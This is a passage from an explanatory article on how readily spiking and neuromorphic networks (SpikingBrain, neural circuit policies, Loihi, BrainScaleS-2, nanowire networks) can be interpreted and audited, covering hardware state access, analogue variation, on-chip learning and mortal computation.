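SpikingBrain, which researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences presented in 2025, offers a less exact comparison. Its 7-billion-parameter version starts with the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, a dense transformer. The developers replaced the attention layers with ones that need less computation, trained the model further, and converted its activations into spike counts. They promote the model for its speed and energy use, and it is unclear whether anyone has traced a circuit in it.

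Because the spiking model was derived from a dense one, researchers could train a sparse autoencoder on the dense parent and check whether its features still describe the spiking model's activity. If they do, analysts could reuse what they know about the parent, but the spikes would have added little to interpretability. If many features have changed, researchers could examine whether the new ones are easier to name, and whether the spikes, the new attention layers or the extra training caused the change.

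### Nineteen neurons that steer a car

People sometimes cite a much smaller network as evidence that brain-like designs are transparent. In 2020, Mathias Lechner, Ramin Hasani and colleagues trained "neural circuit policies" to keep a car in its lane. The part of the network that makes steering decisions has only 19 neurons, sparsely connected in a pattern inspired by the worm *C. elegans*. A person can plot the activity of all 19 during a drive and look for ones that become active on left or right turns.

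These neurons have continuous values that change over time instead of spiking, so the network is closer to a small recurrent network than to a spiking one. A separate set of layers, which contains most of the parameters, first turns camera images into a few signals for the 19 neurons. Understanding all 19 neurons would therefore not explain how the network recognises the edge of a road.

Small size may not be enough to explain why the readable part is readable. Even small circuits can be hard to explain, such as the worm's 302 neurons and some of the three-cell lobster circuits that Prinz and colleagues simulated. The sparse wiring, or the layout that sends signals from sensory neurons to motor neurons, might also help. To find out, researchers could connect the same image layers to 19 fully connected recurrent units, train that network to steer equally well, and ask analysts to predict the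 effect of silencing each unit in the two networks.

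## Reading the state of neuromorphic hardware

Every method described so far requires an analyst to record a network's weights and activity. This is possible when the network runs as software on an ordinary computer, but on a neuromorphic chip it depends on the chip's design. Digital chips store the network's state as bits, which engineers can in principle copy exactly. Analogue chips represent part of the state as physical quantities such as voltages, which engineers have to measure.

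### Copying a digital chip

Intel's Loihi chips are digital. The first generation has 128 cores, each with 1,024 neurons and enough memory for their connections, settings and current state, according to *Low-Power Neuromorphic Hardware for Signal Processing Applications* (2019). Anyone who copied everything in that memory could rerun the network from exactly the same state.

Loihi's "probes" can record spikes, membrane potentials, input currents and weights from a running chip, but *Event-based attention and tracking on neuromorphic hardware* (2019) notes that probing affects the chip's performance.

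Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025) ran Shiu and colleagues' fly model on 12 Loihi 2 chips in *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*. Each chip held about 11,500 neurons but had only 992 spike counters. The team used one counter for each core, which held about 96 neurons on average, and made every spike carry its neuron's number. If two neurons on a core fired in the same time step, the counter counted both spikes but kept only one neuron's number.

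The counter lost fewer than 0.1% of the numbers, because only about 0.3% of the neurons were active, averaging 30 spikes per second. If all 96 neurons on a core had fired independently at that rate, the counter would have lost about 13%. Sparse activity therefore makes this chip easier to record. Even so, recording slowed the chips so much that the team switched it off when measuring speed.

Some neurons fired at different rates on the chips than in the original simulation. Wang and colleagues traced this to two simplifications, one in how outside input reached the neurons and one that limited weights to the range −256 to 255. The limit changed only 0.007% of the weights, but it made a group of neurons fire noticeably faster. When the team added both simplifications to a software simulation, its firing rates matched those on the chips.

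That is good evidence that software can replace the chip, although the test compared average rates, not individual spikes. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) uses a stricter test for a worm model, comparing each neuron's spikes and membrane potential with those in a reference simulation.

### No two silicon neurons alike

BrainScaleS-2, developed at Heidelberg University, sends spikes digitally, but its 512 neurons are analogue circuits. A membrane potential on this chip is a real voltage, and it changes about 1,000 times faster than in a living neuron.

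Small manufacturing differences make these circuits behave differently even with the same settings. Billaudelle, Weis and colleagues (2022), in *An accurate and flexible analog emulation of AdEx neuron dynamics in silicon*, measured how much 128 neurons varied at the ends of their adjustable range:

| Property | Average | Variation between neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest membrane time constant | 0.6 µs | ±0.2 µs (33%) |
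| Longest membrane time constant | 915 µs | ±140 µs (15%) |
| Longest synaptic time constant | 538 µs | ±98 µs (18%) |
| Largest synaptic current | 1.15 µA | ±0.03 µA (3%) |

The membrane time constant sets how slowly a neuron's potential leaks away. Suppose one neuron has a time constant of 775 microseconds and another has 1,055, the two ends of the ±140 range. Both have a threshold of 1 and receive two pulses a millisecond apart, each raising the potential by 0.75. When the second pulse arrives, the first neuron retains 28% of the first pulse, so it reaches 0.96 and does not fire. The second neuron retains 39%, so it reaches 1.04 and fires.

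Engineers reduce these differences by calibration: they measure each circuit and adjust its settings until it behaves as intended. After calibration, all 128 neurons could produce the firing patterns that Billaudelle and colleagues wanted, with slight differences in the number and timing of spikes. *A scalable approach to modeling on accelerated neuromorphic hardware* (Müller, Arnold and colleagues, 2022) reports that calibrating a chip takes a few minutes from an outside computer, or about half a minute with the chip's own processors.

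Calibration does not remove all the variation. *Neuromorphic Hardware In The Loop* (2017) reports that in the previous generation, BrainScaleS-1, most of the remaining variation came from the analogue memory for the settings, which varied from one trial to the next. Analogue circuits also drift with time and temperature.

The weights on BrainScaleS-2 are easy to read because each synapse stores its weight as a 6-bit digital number (Pehle, Billaudelle and colleagues, 2022, *The BrainScaleS-2 Accelerated Neuromorphic System With Hybrid Plasticity*). But the effect of that number depends on the circuits around it, so an analyst also needs measurements of those circuits.

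### Measuring a voltage

Reading an analogue potential takes extra circuitry, and chips have a limited amount of it. On BrainScaleS-1, each chip's 512 neurons share two voltage outputs. *From Clean Room to Machine Room* (2023) reports that each neuron's output amplifier also adds its own constant error, so the measuring equipment needs calibration too.

BrainScaleS-2 offers better access. One set of converters measures many neurons in parallel, while a more precise converter records a single neuron about 29 million times per second. The chip can send out roughly 12 million spikes per second without loss. That averages about 23,000 per second for each of 512 neurons, or 23 per second on the timescale of a living brain.

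Other chips let users read much less of their state. Users of DYNAP-SE, another mixed-signal chip, can record spikes but not potentials or currents, according to *Harnessing Slow Dynamics in Neuromorphic Computation* (2019).

Analogue activity is also hard to repeat. Müller and colleagues write that the activity on BrainScaleS-2 "can neither be interrupted nor exactly repeated". This complicates ablation, in which an analyst silences a neuron to see how the output changes. Suppose an intact network produces between 46 and 54 output spikes when given the same input repeatedly. If it produces 47 with a neuron silenced, that neuron may have had no effect. On a digital chip, the analyst could restart both versions from the same state and attribute any difference to the silenced neuron.

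Averaging over many runs helps, and the chip is fast enough to make this practical. In one of Pehle and colleagues' experiments, a search through different settings took 14 minutes instead of the 9.6 days it would have taken at biological speed. An analyst of BrainScaleS-2 is therefore much better off than a biologist, who has to work with incomplete recordings from different animals.

### When the chip keeps learning

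Even an analyst with perfect access to a network may find that it has changed by the next day, because both Loihi and BrainScaleS-2 can learn during use. *Multi-timescale synaptic plasticity on analog neuromorphic hardware* (2024) describes how BrainScaleS-2's processors can change connections, weights and neuron settings while the network runs.

Suppose a neuron with a threshold of 1 receives pulses from A and B, each with a weight of 0.6. It fires only when both arrive together. If learning raises A's weight to 1.1, the neuron fires for A alone. The earlier explanation, that the neuron detects A and B together, is now wrong, even though only one weight changed.

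Some explanations remain true despite such changes. Pehle and colleagues describe a network that guides a simulated bee back to its nest after a random search for food. The neurons that add up the bee's movements rely on changing weights, so a list of weights from one moment would soon be out of date. But throughout the trip, it remains true that the network adds up the movements and uses the total to steer home. For such networks, an analyst has to explain the learning rule as well as the weights.

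Learning on the chip is optional. Wang and colleagues, for example, kept their fly model's weights fixed. Dense networks can also keep learning after deployment, so this problem is not specific to spiking networks.

### Weights that work on only one device

Ordinary software runs on any suitable computer. In 2022, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton described an alternative called mortal computation, in which a network learns to use the peculiarities of its own hardware, including ones that nobody has measured. The learned weights are useful only on that device, and the computation "dies with the hardware", according to a passage quoted in Kleiner's *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024). *Physical Foundation Models* (2026) quotes Hinton's argument that the appeal of this approach is lower energy use.

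For example, a neuron with a threshold of 1 might have to fire after two pulses but not after one. On the device that learned the task, the synapse delivers only 90% of its nominal strength, so a weight of 0.9 adds 0.81 per pulse and the neuron fires on the second pulse. On a second device, the synapse delivers 115%, so the same weight adds 1.035 and the neuron fires after a single pulse.

This would make inspection harder because researchers usually study copies. They can damage a copy without harming the original, and other groups can use their own copies to check the results. With a mortal network, researchers would have to experiment on the only working version. They could train a second device to imitate it, but that device might reach the same answers in a different way, as might Jung's dense substitutes for spiking networks.

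Kleiner points out that mortal computation could be ordinary computation whose details an outsider does not fully know, or it could depend on physical properties that the standard theory of computation leaves out. In the first case, someone with enough measurements could simulate it.

Even under the second meaning, simulation may be possible. Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* that an analogue machine that tolerates small disturbances can compute only what a digital computer can. A useful device has to tolerate some noise, so the main obstacle to simulating one is probably measuring the device accurately enough.

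A network trained on analogue hardware isn't always tied to one device. *Transferable Learning on Analog Hardware* (2022) describes a way to train one faulty optical chip so that the model also works on other chips with different faults. Those networks don't spike, but the result suggests that whether a network is tied to one device depends partly on how it was trained.

### Hardware that assembles itself

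Engineers at least know how all these chips are wired, but they may not know the wiring of nanowire networks, which Rager and Webster discuss in a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. To make one, researchers place a drop of liquid containing tiny wires on an insulating surface. The wires settle into a different arrangement on every device, and electrical signals can later change the junctions between them.

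Researchers send signals in and out through a limited number of contacts, and measurements at those contacts may not reveal the wiring. A resistance of 4 ohms between two contacts could come from two 2-ohm junctions in series, or from a 1-ohm junction and a 3-ohm junction.

Rager and Webster argue that building such an unknown structure into an AI system would be a major challenge for interpretability. It is well established that the way these devices are made gives each one unique wiring, but the claim that they would be hard to interpret is not backed by an experiment. Rager and Webster also acknowledge that researchers cannot yet control changes in the networks well enough for most AI uses. They recommend studying the physics of the devices now, partly because it could help people interpret them later.

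### Can auditors keep up?

In *Governance at the Edge of Architecture*, Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal (2026) argue that auditors need new methods for neuromorphic systems, and that researchers should develop these alongside the hardware. Rules such as the EU's AI Act assume that developers can document a system's internal workings. According to Kashif and colleagues, a chip that keeps learning undermines this assumption because its weights are hard to record, freeze or reproduce. They also expect heatmaps based on millions of spiking neurons to be unintelligible, and recommend studying attractors and synchrony instead.

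Their measurements concern energy and speed. In their main example, IBM's NorthPole chip produced about 73 times as many words or word fragments per unit of energy as an Nvidia H100. This supports their point that the amount of computing, which regulators use to identify powerful models, is a poor measure of efficiency. It does not support their claims about inspection, because the model on NorthPole was a 3-billion-parameter transformer that engineers had prepared in advance.

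The claim that auditors cannot inspect the weights is supported only by argument, and it is too broad. BrainScaleS-2 stores its weights in readable digital memory, even though its neurons are analogue, and Loihi's probes can record weights. The claim is more plausible for devices that store weights as physical properties of a material.

Kashif and colleagues propose that chips report a weight-change ratio, the fraction of weights that changed during a given period. If 131 of BrainScaleS-2's 131,072 synapses changed, the ratio would be about 0.1%. A sudden rise could alert an auditor to new learning or tampering without revealing the weights.

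This would be a useful alarm, but a low ratio would not show that an old explanation still holds. In the example with A and B, changing one weight changed what the neuron detects. The simulated bee could instead set off false alarms, since its weights change during normal operation. Auditors would also need to repeat tests of the network's behaviour. Kashif and colleagues also recommend building secure audit logs into the hardware, but they have not tested either proposal on a working system.

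### When a simulation is enough

Many of these difficulties disappear if engineers train a network in software and then load it onto a digital chip, because analysts can study the software version. The two versions may differ slightly. For example, *Toward stochastic neural computing* (2023) describes scaling a network's weights for Loihi and rounding them down to whole numbers. Changing very few weights can have visible effects, as in the fly model, so analysts should include the chip's rounding and limits when they simulate the network.

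Logs of spikes can also be compact. In the fly experiment, about 400 active neurons firing 30 times per second would produce 12,000 spikes in a second. Storing each spike's neuron and time step in four bytes would take about 50 kilobytes. Storing the potentials of all 138,000 neurons at each of the 10,000 time steps would take 2.8 gigabytes, at two bytes per value. An analyst who also has the weights, the starting state and the outside input can recalculate every potential on a digital chip by simulating it. For an analogue chip, the recalculated values would only be approximate.

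Simulating a spiking network gives analysts the same access they already have to dense networks, so it is not an advantage. On analogue hardware, analysts can lose that access to both kinds of network. BrainScaleS-2 can also run non-spiking networks, and *Inference with Artificial Neural Networks on Analog Neuromorphic Hardware* (2020) explains that, without calibration, differences between the chip's circuits would distort these networks' weights and activity too.
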